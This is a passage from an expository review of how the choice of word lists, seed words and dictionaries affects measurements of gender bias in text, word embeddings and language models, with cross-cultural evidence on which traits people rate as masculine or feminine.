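The political dictionary also tends to score enthusiasm as feminine. Roberts and Utych found that people tended to give more masculine ratings to words that are negative or suggest dominance. The dictionary's masculine entries include "terrorist", "violent" and "prison", while its feminine entries include "love", "cute" and "adorable". ReDial's workers told each other which films they enjoyed, so their conversations will tend to score as more feminine. If they had discussed films they hated, the result might have been more masculine, even if they had talked about women and men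 in the same way.

Some words fit one dataset better than the other. The political dictionary lists "power" as masculine. In MASSIVE the word referred to electricity, as in "save power". One ReDial worker wrote of the "all-powerful Hela", which is closer to the meaning the raters presumably had in mind, but Hela is a female villain, so the example does not show a connection between power and men.

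The same entries can work well in other kinds of text. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) also counts "kind" and "warm" as communal words, but in reference letters written by language models, where "warm" describes a candidate's character rather than the weather.

The comparison supports Seaborn and colleagues' claim that a dictionary depends on its setting, but not their claim that it depends on who made it. Both dictionaries are in English and come from North America, and the study did not compare list-makers from different backgrounds. Seaborn and colleagues also suggested that the older dictionary may be out of date because attitudes to women's work may have changed since 2011. That is possible, but the result doesn't need this explanation, since "is it warm outside" has nothing to do with gender, whatever people think about women's work.

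### How common are errors of this kind?

Researchers who count words to measure emotions have measured the same problem more precisely. In *Choosing the Right Words*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) tested the emotion categories of LIWC, a widely used word-counting tool, on Facebook posts. They drew 1,000 posts containing a listed word from a collection of 12.7 million, and three people judged whether the word contributed to the positive or negative emotion it was supposed to indicate. It did in 70.4% of cases. The judges were lenient and accepted "Happy New Year" as an expression of positive emotion.

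One annotator then sorted about 100 of the errors by cause. The most common cause, with 38 cases, was a word used in a different sense, such as "living" in "living in a music video", which the dictionary lists as a sign of being full of life. Another 15 words were the wrong part of speech, such as "play" in a post inviting people to a play. In 16 cases the writer had negated the word, as in "don't be afraid". Stems also caused a few errors. For example, the entry "numb*" matches any word that begins with those letters, including "number".

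Accuracy also depended on the setting. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bantum and Owen that checked the same tool on posts to an online support group for people with breast cancer. Only 31% of the words it picked out expressed the intended emotion. The two studies may have applied different standards, so the 31% and 70% figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that one check on one kind of text is not enough.

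Dictionaries usually store only a word's spelling, so they cannot distinguish the noun "play" from the verb. This could affect measures of gender bias even when the noun and verb have related meanings. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* found that language models associate verbs with men more strongly than they do nouns, by 0.29 standard deviations.

Schwartz and colleagues dealt with this by deleting ambiguous words from the dictionary. They used texts in which people had already marked the sense of each word to estimate how often a word appears in its most frequent sense and part of speech, then removed words that often appear in other senses. The shorter dictionary missed more expressions of emotion, but a larger share of its matches were correct, which is a sensible trade-off when there are millions of posts to count.

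Their method has the advantage that nobody decides which words to remove by looking at the results. But it assumes that a word's most frequent sense is the one intended in the dictionary, which would be false for a word like "warm" if people mostly use it for temperature.

### The AVA dictionary

Seaborn and colleagues made the decisions by hand. They did not trust their first results, so they listed words that the existing dictionaries treat as gendered but that have other uses in conversations with a voice assistant. They called the list Ambiguity for Virtual Assistants (AVA).

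A word qualified if it came from one of the two dictionaries, appeared in MASSIVE or ReDial, and either lacked the expected gender association in this setting or had it in only some of its uses. "Strength", for example, can describe a man's muscles or the volume of a speaker.

The first author read through the datasets and picked out words that might be ambiguous. All three authors then rated each word, supported each rating with an example, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They kept 44 of the 185 initial terms. The original dictionaries had labelled 26 of these masculine and 18 feminine. The 44 include "love", "kind", "warm", "quiet", "power", "soft" and "strong". The published file lists each word's original label alongside examples from the data, so readers can check the decisions.

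The paper describes the three raters in some detail, which most makers of word lists do not. The first author had two decades of experience in the technology industry and had published feminist research on robots. The second had a doctorate in engineering, had worked with social robots for nine years and had run workshops on equity and diversity. The third was a doctoral student who followed LGBTQ+ issues. All were native or fluent English speakers and worked at universities in Japan or Canada.

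The three raters agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.988 or higher, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It is unclear from the paper whether this figure describes the ratings before or after the discussions. Either way, the raters had designed the study together, so their agreement is weak evidence that other people would make the same choices.

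Removing the AVA words transformed the results:

| Text | Masculine before | Feminine before | Masculine after | Feminine after | Masculine share before | Masculine share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 106 | 152 | 54 | 12 | 41.1% | 81.8% |
| ReDial | 1,787 | 14,910 | 1,344 | 1,128 | 10.7% | 54.4% |

In both datasets about 92% of the feminine matches disappeared, compared with 49% of the masculine matches in MASSIVE and 25% in ReDial. The feminine matches fell more even though AVA contains more masculine words, because its feminine words are much more common. Seaborn and colleagues concluded that both datasets have a masculine bias once ambiguous words are excluded, and that the bias is stronger in MASSIVE.

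Deleting a word removes all its occurrences, including any that might be relevant. Deleting "strong" stops a request for strong coffee from counting as masculine, but it also excludes a description of a strong man. Seaborn and colleagues recognised this limitation. They did not necessarily recommend using AVA to delete words, and suggested that researchers could also use it to draw attention to ambiguity.

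### Does the masculine result hold up?

The original feminine result for ReDial was clearly an artefact, because deleting "love", "hope" and "kind" is enough to overturn it, even without relying on the three raters' judgements. The evidence for the masculine result that replaced it is much weaker.

In MASSIVE, 25 of the 54 remaining masculine matches are the word "dog". Seaborn and colleagues asked why there were so few cats. They would have expected about ten mentions based on American pet ownership figures. Half of the mentions they did find referred to a person's name. They suggested the imbalance may reflect an old association of dogs with masculinity and cats with femininity. Even if it does, someone who asks a voice assistant about a dog is not talking about men. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), a study of bias in sentiment ratings, left animal words out of its list of 685 gender terms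 because bias about people might not carry over to animals.

"Dog" stayed in the count because of how Seaborn and colleagues defined ambiguity. AVA's rules exclude words that have a special use in the setting of voice assistants, and "dog" means the same thing there as anywhere else, although its masculine label is doubtful in any setting. Without "dog", the count for MASSIVE is 29 masculine words and 12 feminine ones. Masculine words still lead, but the total is only 41 words in a text of almost 114,000. Seven of the 29 are "active", which could easily describe an alarm, and five are "teacher", which few people would expect to find on a masculine list.

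The ReDial result depends on similar choices. AVA includes "strong" but not "intense", which occurs 157 times and is labelled masculine in the political dictionary. In a conversation about films, "intense" describes a thriller at least as naturally as a man. If the raters had removed it too, there would have been 1,187 masculine matches and 1,128 feminine ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing "cute" would instead have increased the masculine lead, because it accounts for 553 of the 1,128 remaining feminine matches.

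About half of the remaining masculine matches in ReDial are "man" (365) and "guy" (300). Both are gender-marked words, though this part of the study was meant to find less obviously gendered language.

Seaborn and colleagues reported chi-square values of 26.73 for MASSIVE and 18.87 for ReDial, both far above what chance would produce. They had planned to correct for the unequal numbers of masculine and feminine words in the dictionaries. But the reported values match only a test that expects an even split between masculine and feminine words, as in the formula above, which for MASSIVE gives $(54-12)^2/66=26.73$.

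The two dictionaries combined, minus AVA, contain about 93 masculine and 58 feminine words. These counts are approximate because some words are in both dictionaries and the totals in the paper do not quite match. If every entry were equally likely to match, about 62% of the matches in an unbiased text would be masculine, rather than 50%. ReDial's masculine share is 54.4%, so by this standard its conversations lean slightly feminine. MASSIVE's share is 81.8%, but it falls to 71% without "dog", and with so few words the remaining gap could be chance.

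The number of entries in a dictionary is a crude standard, since "love" will match more often than "adorable" in almost any text. A better standard would be how often the same words occur in ordinary conversation. If "guy" were no more frequent in ReDial than in other informal English, it would be hard to attribute its frequency to anything specific to the dataset.

Choosing which words to exclude after seeing the counts also risks biasing the results. Seaborn and colleagues publicly registered their original procedure before the analysis, but they created AVA in response to its results and then applied it to the same data. They knew which label each word carried and roughly how much it contributed. This knowledge could have influenced borderline decisions even if they intended no particular outcome. They could have guarded against this by choosing the ambiguous words from one half of the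 data and counting in the other, or by asking raters who could not see the labels. *Gender Bias in BERT* offers another safeguard by reporting results for both its full list and a shorter list of mostly unambiguous terms, so readers can see how much the choice of words matters.

AVA is therefore useful as a list of words to check, but it is no more neutral than the dictionaries it corrects. Seaborn and colleagues called it a starter kit and called for more words and for controlled studies with gender-diverse participants. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), which examines pronouns in conversations with ChatGPT, cites their paper, but no other group appears to have tested AVA or published a critique of it.

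### Lists of gender-marked words

In a second study, Seaborn and colleagues looked at gender-marked words, pronouns and names. People rarely disagree about marked words, so one might expect the lists to agree too.

Two word lists gave opposite results on the MASSIVE dataset. Seaborn and colleagues used a list of 409 gender-marked words from Dinan and colleagues' project and the much longer Gendered Words Dataset, for which volunteers labelled 6,244 words that refer to people, taken from the WordNet database. They counted 185 masculine and 243 feminine words with Dinan and colleagues' list, but 256 masculine and 209 feminine words with the Gendered Words Dataset. Both differences were statistically significant.

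Again, the result depended on individual words. "Mom" occurs 63 times, and without it Dinan and colleagues' list would have given 185 masculine and 180 feminine matches. The longer list's most frequent matches included "amazon" (33) and "tom" (32). An amazon can be a tall, strong woman, but people talking to an Amazon product may mean the company or its products. "Tom" seems to have referred to people in users' contacts and to celebrities. If the list treats "tom" as masculine, leaving it out reduces the masculine lead to 224 against 209, which is no longer significant. If it treats "amazon" as feminine, leaving that out as well makes the lead significant again.

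These errors arise from the meanings of words, not from opinions about gender. Even if everyone agrees that an amazon is a woman, the count can be misleading because the program cannot distinguish the word from the name of the retailer. Similarly, "king" mostly referred to well-known restaurants, places and people.

The choice of dictionary made little difference on ReDial, where there were thousands of matches with words that specify gender. With either list, 68% of the marked words were masculine. The lists share many common words, such as "man", "guy" and "husband", so they were bound to agree to some extent. The result also doesn't depend much on "actor" and "actors", which occur 749 times and which many people use for women. Without them, Dinan and colleagues' list would still give 65%.

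The list of names also had problems. It comes from American records that go back to 1879, and it includes "Great" as a masculine name. ReDial's workers wrote "great" 14,330 times, presumably mostly to praise films, and these matches made up more than a quarter of the 49,909 masculine names that the program counted. The list also includes "Awesome" as a gender-neutral name, which added 1,604 matches.

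Pronouns caused fewer problems. Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by 3,501 to 1,411 in ReDial and by 71 to 50 in MASSIVE, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Gender-neutral pronouns were more common than either masculine or feminine ones, though "they" often referred to several people or to things such as emails. Some apparent neopronouns, which are newer alternatives to "he" and "she", were typing errors or "em" used for "them".

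The share of masculine words in MASSIVE ranged from 15% to 82%, depending on the dictionary. Seaborn and colleagues interpreted the overall pattern as masculine bias. Where feminine words were more frequent, they argued that words like "mom", "wife" and "girlfriend" reflect conventional heterosexual family roles, in which mothers do most of the caring. This may be a fair reading of those words. But if a surplus of either masculine or feminine words indicates masculine bias, the counts cannot show whether that bias exists, and the argument has to rest on how people used the words.

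### Bias that no listed word captures

Dictionaries can undercount gendered language as well as overcount it because of ambiguous words. The two dictionaries of gender-associated words had 209 entries in total, of which only 51 occurred in MASSIVE and 113 in ReDial. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) shows two biographies written by a language model, one noticeably more assertive than the other, in which a program that searches for agentic and communal words finds none. The paper also names several studies from 2016 to 2022 that had already counted such words, so Seaborn and colleagues had more lists to choose from than they realised.

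Wan and Chang measured how well word matching works on sentences whose labels people had checked. They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies, once to sound agentic and once to sound communal. Two native speakers of English then relabelled the results and removed unclear cases, which left 3,724 sentences. Matching words from a list classified 46.65% of the test sentences correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. A trained classifier got 91.69% right.

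The classifier had an advantage because ChatGPT wrote its training sentences in the same way as the test sentences. It might do worse on letters written by people, and there is no reason to expect it to reach 92% on requests to a voice assistant. Like Dinan and colleagues' classifier, it also depends on the source of its labels, here ChatGPT's rewriting and two people's judgements.

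## Experiments that change the word list and keep the text fixed

The two dictionaries that Seaborn and colleagues compared differed in size, purpose and age, so it was hard to tell which difference caused their opposite results. Word embeddings allow a cleaner test. A researcher can swap one list of seed words for another and recalculate the score on the same embedding, so any change in the score must come from the words.

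Antoniak and Mimno ran tests of this kind alongside their survey of published lists. They used small, specialised collections of the sort a historian or sociologist might study: 8,888 articles from the *New York Times*, about 28,000 Wikipedia articles, and two sets of reader reviews from the book site Goodreads, one of romance novels and one of history books and biographies. A few documents can noticeably change a word's vector in collections this small, so they drew 20 random samples from each collection, allowing the same document to appear more than once, and trained a separate embedding on each sample. If the bias scores from two lists differ by more than each list's scores vary across the 20 embeddings, the difference probably comes from the lists.

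### Six lists of words for women

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to compare how negatively reviewers portray women in two genres. The scholar takes a published list of female words and measures its cosine similarity to the average of 25 unpleasant words, such as "filth" and "murder". Antoniak and Mimno made this measurement with six lists from five earlier papers.

All six lists gave similar scores for romance reviews, but their scores for history and biography reviews varied widely. The two genres looked much the same with some lists and quite different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from. Scores varied similarly in the much larger Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, so the small size of the collections cannot fully explain the variation.

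Some of this variation is unsurprising because the lists contain different kinds of words. Caliskan and colleagues' list has everyday words such as "sister" and "she". A 2019 list by Hoyle and colleagues adds "empress", "queen" and "witch". Zhao and colleagues supplied two lists, one with words like "nun" and "widow" and another with occupations stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "socialite". In reviews of history books, "queen" and "widow" probably occur near wars and executions more often than "she" does, which would bring them closer to "murder". That would reflect the books' subject matter and reveal little about the reviewers' view of women.

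The test also had no lists of words for men. These words might be even closer to "murder" in history reviews, so the scores cannot show whether reviewers portray women more negatively than men.

Another of their measures, coherence, captures how well an embedding separates a pair of lists. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the axis between the two lists, then takes the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the Wikipedia embeddings, a pair of lists with family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. Another pair, which included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" on one side and "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" on the other, scored only 0.375. Hardly anyone would dispute the gender of these words, but the embeddings still separated the second pair of lists poorly.

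### Matched and shuffled pairs

The gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues depends on ten matched pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the same 20 words into new female–male pairs, such as herself–man and gal–John. In the *New York Times* embeddings, a single direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other when they used the original pairs, but no direction dominated when they used the shuffled ones.

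This probably happens because the words in a mismatched pair differ in more than gender. "She" and "he" are pronouns with the same grammatical role, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share and leaves gender. Subtracting "man" from "herself" also leaves the difference between a noun and a reflexive pronoun. Across ten shuffled pairs, these other differences point in many directions and make gender harder to isolate. WEAT avoids this problem because it averages each list separately, so the order of the words doesn't matter.

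Antoniak and Mimno also looked at which words lay at the two ends of each direction. With the matched pairs, "herself", "her", "she" and "pregnant" were near one end, and "his", "himself", "baseball" and "pitching" near the other. The articles date from April to June 2016, during the baseball season, so even well-matched seeds produced a direction that was partly about sport. With shuffled pairs, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all appeared at the same end.

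A strong main direction does not prove that the word pairs are good. When the researchers used words for wealth and poverty, shuffled pairs produced a stronger main direction than sensible pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". For lists of names, shuffling made no significant difference.

They then tested whether the similarity of the two lists matters. They generated artificial lists, each with a random noun and its four nearest neighbours in the embedding, and paired them up. The more similar two lists were, the less of the variation their main direction explained, with a correlation of −0.67 in the Wikipedia embeddings. This makes sense, since two lists of foods, for example, have no consistent difference for the method to find. Using artificial lists let them control for word frequency and part of speech, but the results don't show how strong the effect is for lists of gendered words.

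Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's experiments. They had to write all the code themselves because the original was unpublished. They confirmed that scores vary widely between female lists and that shuffling can spoil the gender direction. In their shuffled version, "she" and "his" ended up next to each other.

The correlation with similarity was reproduced less consistently. Van der Togt and colleagues found it again in the Wikipedia articles and also in the *New York Times*, but in the two Goodreads collections the trend was almost absent or slightly positive. But coherence fell as similarity rose in all four collections. The value of −0.67 therefore describes only one collection and one measure. Because the reproduction used the original texts and published seed lists, it checks the calculations well but is a weaker test of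 whether the findings extend to other lists.

### Choosing seeds to get a result

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) concluded that someone using WEAT could make virtually any word look gender-biased relative to another by choosing contrived seed words. They also proved that the test systematically overestimates bias.

The formula for the effect size helps to show how little it can take. Suppose each target list contains only one word, and the associations of the two words with the male seeds are $p$ and $q$. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so the effect size is:

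$$d=\frac{p-q}{|p-q|/2}=\pm 2$$

With only two words to compare, the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible. It is the same whether "lamp" is closer than "carpet" to the male seeds by 0.001 or by 0.5. When the gap is tiny, a researcher can reverse the result by choosing seeds that make "carpet" slightly closer. The p-value offers some protection, because with two words it cannot fall below 0.5.

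Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement called relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the difference between two seed vectors, $x$ and $y$, scales it to a length of 1, and measures how far a word's vector $w$ extends in that direction:

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

They thought RIPA had an advantage over WEAT because it does not depend on which pair of seeds is chosen. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on 320 occupations in the Google News embedding. They scored each occupation with each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, using three scoring rules. The first was the difference between two cosines, as in WEAT, the second was RIPA, and the third counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours leaned male and how many leaned female.

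They used each pair to label every occupation male or female, then measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring rule | Agreement between the ten pairs (kappa) | Swaps that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of cosines | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

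RIPA was no more stable than the rule it was meant to improve on. By RIPA, "surgeon" leans male with the pair she–he but female with woman–man. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten word pairs under either RIPA or the difference of cosines, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbour count.

Some of these reversals may be harmless, because many occupations have only weak links to either gender and a trivial change can turn a score just above zero negative. But the last column of the table suggests that many of the changes were substantial. The standard deviation used there was calculated from about 48,000 common words, so a typical swap moved an occupation a long way relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

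Changes unrelated to gender also affected the measured bias. Using the pair she–he, Zhang and colleagues found that "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" female. When they replaced gal–guy with Gal–Guy, the results from the two pairs barely agreed (a kappa of 0.03 for the difference of cosines). Capitalized, "Guy" is also a man's name, so this change partly alters the meaning.

Zhang and colleagues then tested words that had an expected gender. They used 26 names of male and female animals, such as "hen" and "rooster", and 58 words based on Bem's 1974 list of traits. Average agreement with the expected gender ranged from 0.17 to 0.42. With the pair woman–man, the neighbour count labelled "bull" female and "compassionate" male. The animals are the fairer test, because whether "compassionate" is feminine is a matter of opinion. But animal names can have other meanings, as in the "bull markets"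 that news articles often mention.

### How consistent are the scores?

In psychology, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, applied this idea to 23 gender pairs taken from two earlier papers. They used three collections of text, one from Wikipedia and two from the discussion site Reddit, where the forums were about science and history. For each collection they trained 32 embeddings with each of two algorithms, skip-gram and GloVe. The 32 embeddings differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then examined three kinds of reliability:

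| Kind of reliability | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The random numbers used in training | Mostly acceptable |
| Inter-rater consistency | The scoring rule | Mostly low |
| Internal consistency | The words within a list, or the gender pairs | Mostly acceptable, but dependent on the topic and text |

Test-retest reliability was above 0.6 for most words and pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Rare words were less reliable. In the Wikipedia embeddings trained with skip-gram, about 0.1% of the full vocabulary scored below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words. Singular pairs such as boy–girl were usually more reliable than plural ones such as boys–girls.

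For inter-rater consistency, the "raters" were the same three scoring rules that Zhang and colleagues had tested. Their scores were generally inconsistent, even though the correlation between any two rules was between 0.84 and 0.92. This can happen because correlation ignores differences in scale, which the stricter measure of consistency penalises. Two rules can rank words in much the same order but give different scores for how biased each word is. The choice of embedding algorithm accounted for about 43% of the variation in how consistently the rules scored a word, and the choice of text for only about 3%.

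Du and colleagues measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. For $n$ items, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ the variance of their sum, the formula is:

$$\alpha=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Alpha is high when the items rise and fall together. It was generally above 0.7, the usual threshold, both for the gender pairs and for eight-word lists on topics such as careers, family and mathematics. But it varied with the text. The mathematics words were consistent in the science forum but much less so in the history forum, so a list that works in one community can fail in another, even when both write in English.

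The good result for gender pairs seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that different pairs often disagree. The explanation lies in how alpha works. If all the pairs vary equally and have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, the formula becomes:

$$\alpha=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation is only about 0.09. Two pairs can therefore disagree about many words while the average over all 23 remains fairly stable. This is a strong argument for using many pairs, and it weakens the case against embeddings in general. However, averaging removes only errors that differ from pair to pair, so it does not help when all the pairs share the same fault. If every pair came from words for family members, for example, the average would reliably mix gender with family life.

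Du and colleagues found that scores are often repeatable. Repeatability is necessary for measuring gender bias but not sufficient, and they did not test validity.

### Frequent and rare seed words

When a researcher replaces "woman" with "stewardess", the new seed differs in meaning and is also much rarer. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of meaning and frequency by keeping the seeds the same and changing how often one of them occurred.

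In one experiment, researchers shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia at random, so that every word kept its frequency but lost its usual contexts. They then trained embeddings on the shuffled text. Any two words should have been about as similar as any other two, but frequent words still looked similar to one another, which cannot reflect their meaning.

For the main experiment, Valentini and colleagues returned to the real text and scored words by their similarity to "she" minus their similarity to "he". In that text, "he" occurred about 12 million times and "she" about 3.5 million times. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until about a million occurrences remained, then 100,000, then 10,000. Because the deletions were random, "he" still appeared in the same kinds of context.

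The scores of 4,384 common English words changed considerably. The effect was strongest with GloVe, where frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" became rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". With another algorithm, FastText, every word eventually leaned female. Skip-gram scores were more stable and showed a clear effect only for very frequent words.

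These are extreme cases, since no one would compare "she" with a pronoun several hundred times rarer. But the same problem can arise in ordinary research, because published lists mix very common words with rare ones, and a seed that is common in newspapers may be rare in film scripts. A difference between two texts may then partly reflect how often the seeds occur. According to Antoniak and Mimno, Ethayarajh and colleagues had already shown that WEAT needs paired seeds of similar frequency. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing two lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies match. They acknowledge that balancing every word in a long list is difficult.

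### Verbs, nouns and example sentences

Word class can also affect a score. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, covers 12 models, from older word embeddings to recent generative models. After removing gender-marked words and nouns for people, Guilbeault and Desikan found that verbs were more male-associated than nouns for physical things by 0.29 standard deviations, and adverbs by 0.33. Abstract words in general also leaned male, but abstractness does not fully explain the result, since adjectives are abstract too and did not lean male.

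If a list of agentic words is mostly verbs, such as "compete" and "decide", and a list of communal words is mostly nouns, such as "family" and "home", the agentic list will probably lean male even if its verbs are no more masculine than other verbs. Guilbeault and Desikan connect the male lean of verbs to the stereotype that men act, so word class may itself carry some gendered meaning. But to find out whether "compete" is masculine, a researcher should compare it with other verbs. The difference between word classes is modest and matters most when the result is already close to zero.

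Newer language models such as Llama internally produce contextual embeddings, in which "warm" has a different vector in every sentence instead of the single vector it has in an older embedding. This could help with the ambiguity that spoiled the counts of voice commands, but the researcher now has to choose example sentences as well as words.

In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) examined 12 openly available models with up to eight billion parameters. They used a dictionary from social psychology to define a direction from low to high warmth and another from low to high competence. Then they checked whether other words from the dictionary fell on the correct side. They tried the words in sentences written by a language model, in example sentences from dictionaries, in Reddit comments, and without a sentence.

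The effect of the sentences depended on the model. Llama-3-8B was about equally accurate with all four, while Gemma-2B's accuracy varied a good deal. GPT-2 did much worse with Reddit comments, and BERT did worse when words had no context. This experiment tested how accurately the models placed dictionary words, so it does not show how much their gender bias scores would change with other sentences. But if a model often puts "friendly" on the wrong side, its score for how warm women are means little.

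Schuster and colleagues also compared two ways of representing gender. With 100 female and 100 male first names, all 12 models showed a statistically significant bias, usually linking women with warmth and men with competence. With nine gender-marked words on each side, such as "aunt" and "uncle", far fewer differences were significant, though most were in the same direction. The length of the list may explain this contrast better than its content, because a test with so few words has little statistical power. A researcher using only the short list might have concluded that several models were unbiased.

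### When large lists agree

There is also good evidence that changing the list can make little difference. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2019) tested seven widely used embeddings with 17 sentiment lexicons, which label words as positive or negative. He built axes for gender, ethnicity, age, wealth, religion, politics and other social categories, and measured whether positive words lay closer to one end of each axis. The results from the different lexicons had an average correlation of 0.84. The lexicons came from different research projects and ranged from 50 words to several thousand, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

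The results were also fairly robust to the choice of words that defined the axes. Rozado removed a random quarter of these words, recalculated the results 500 times and found almost no change on average. Even when he removed three quarters, the direction of a bias rarely reversed. Similarly, Guilbeault and Desikan found that five gender pairs gave nearly the same estimate as ten. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review for social psychologists, that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias.

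These results are fair evidence that not every embedding score is just a product of its word list. They are weaker evidence about lists of masculine and feminine words, because people agree on sentiment much more easily than on gender. Almost any list-maker will label "murder" negative and "joy" positive, whereas the gender ratings that Roberts and Utych collected varied with the raters' politics.

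The correlation of 0.84 also covers all the social categories together. Lexicons that place positive words closer to wealth, youth and beauty can correlate highly and still give different results for gender. Most of the lexicons placed positive words closer to women, but the 50-word list from WEAT showed no association on the main male–female axis. It also gave the opposite result to most other lexicons on religion. Rozado attributed this to the list's small size, but even the large lexicon he used for his main analysis missed a slight negative association with nouns for African Americans that many of the others detected.

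Most importantly, the 17 lexicons changed the words for good and bad but kept the same words for men and women. Removing words at random does change the gender list, but the same person still chose all the remaining words. Rozado did compare different gender lists once. Most embeddings linked women with positive words when he defined the axis with words such as "man" and "woman", but the association almost disappeared in five of the seven embeddings when he used popular first names instead.

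A comparable test for gender would apply a dozen or more dictionaries of gender-associated words, made by different groups of people, to the same embeddings. High correlations between the results would be strong evidence that who makes the dictionary matters little. Neither Rozado nor Du and colleagues did this, and the gender pairs that Du and colleagues found consistent were mostly gender-marked words, not gender-associated ones.

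## Which words people in different groups and countries rate as gendered

Experiments on embeddings show how much a score depends on the words, but not whether people from different backgrounds would choose different words. Psychologists have studied this for more than forty years by giving the same words to people in several countries or social groups and comparing their answers. Their raters agree more than Seaborn and colleagues' claim suggests, but a few common words are rated as masculine in one country and feminine in another.

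### Personality traits in 25 countries

For a study first published in 1982, John Williams and Deborah Best had about 100 university students in each of 25 countries judge 300 adjectives. Half of the students were women, and the countries included Nigeria, India, Japan, Peru, Finland and the United States. Williams, Satterwhite and Best (1999), in *Pancultural Gender Stereotypes Revisited*, describe the method. The students said whether people in their culture associated each adjective more often with men, more often with women, or with neither in particular. If $m$ students chose men and $f$ students chose women, the adjective's score in that country is:

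$$M\%=100\times\frac{m}{m+f}$$

An adjective counted as masculine if it scored 67 or more and as feminine if it scored 33 or less, so either label required about twice as many votes for that gender as for the other.

By their average scores across all 25 countries, 79 adjectives were masculine, 56 feminine and 165 neither. "Tough" scored 91, and "dominant", which is also in Gaucher and colleagues' dictionary for job advertisements, scored 87. At the other end of the scale, "affectionate" scored 10 and "sensitive" 14. With an average of 91, "tough" could have scored below 50 in at most four of the 25 countries.

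In every country studied, the adjectives that students linked with men were stronger and more active than those they linked with women. The masculine words always ranked higher on dominance and aggression, and the feminine words on nurturance and deference. The division into agentic and communal words is therefore found outside the United States too. Countries differed in which stereotype was more flattering.

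The formula ignores students who chose neither gender, which can make agreement look stronger than it was. If 88 of 100 students see no difference, ten choose men and two choose women, the adjective scores 83, the same as if 83 students chose men and 17 chose women. A high score therefore doesn't show that most people think of the word as masculine.

Translation is another difficulty, since the students answered in 14 languages besides English. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that single words are hard to translate but note that the list contains many near-synonyms, such as "steady" and "stable". One bad translation would hardly affect the overall pattern. A bad translation would matter more in a dictionary, where a program looks up each word separately. "Curious", for example, had a feminine average of 24, which may partly reflect translation, because French *curieux* can also mean "nosy".

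### Where the pattern weakens

Pakistan and Japan had the least typical results, so Williams and colleagues examined them more closely. They used other students' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how strongly each adjective implies each of five broad personality traits. The largest departure from the general pattern was in agreeableness, the trait closest to what communal words describe.

| | Agreeableness of masculine words | Agreeableness of feminine words |
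|---|---|---|
| All 25 countries | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| Pakistan | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Japan | 3.30 | 2.81 |

The Japanese students linked the more agreeable words with men. Their masculine words also scored higher on the other four traits, including conscientiousness and emotional stability, so they may have given men the more favourable words in general rather than considering kindness especially masculine. A dictionary that labelled agreeable words feminine would have matched these students' answers poorly. The data are more than four decades old, so they are weak evidence about Japan today.

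A shared list also leaves out local associations. In Pakistan 178 adjectives counted as masculine or feminine, and in Japan 170, compared with 135 when ratings were averaged across all countries. At least 43 of the Pakistani labels and 35 of the Japanese ones are therefore missing from the shared list. Some of these words may have crossed the threshold by chance, since each country had only about 100 raters.

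One explanation for such exceptions is that societies credit men with the traits they value most. Cuddy and colleagues proposed this in 2015, after finding in Williams and Best's data that students in more individualistic countries assigned men more individualistic traits and fewer collectivistic ones. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (2024) compares 62 countries on beliefs about how men should behave. A country's individualism predicted how communal people thought men should be, but not how agentic. This suggests that lists of communal words are more likely to need local checking than lists of agentic words.

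Some of Gaucher and colleagues' words came from a list by Bem (1974), which was also based on beliefs about how people should behave. Bem chose 20 masculine and 20 feminine traits by how desirable judges considered them for each sex, not by which traits men and women said they had. People in two countries could agree about what men are like but disagree about which traits are desirable in a man.

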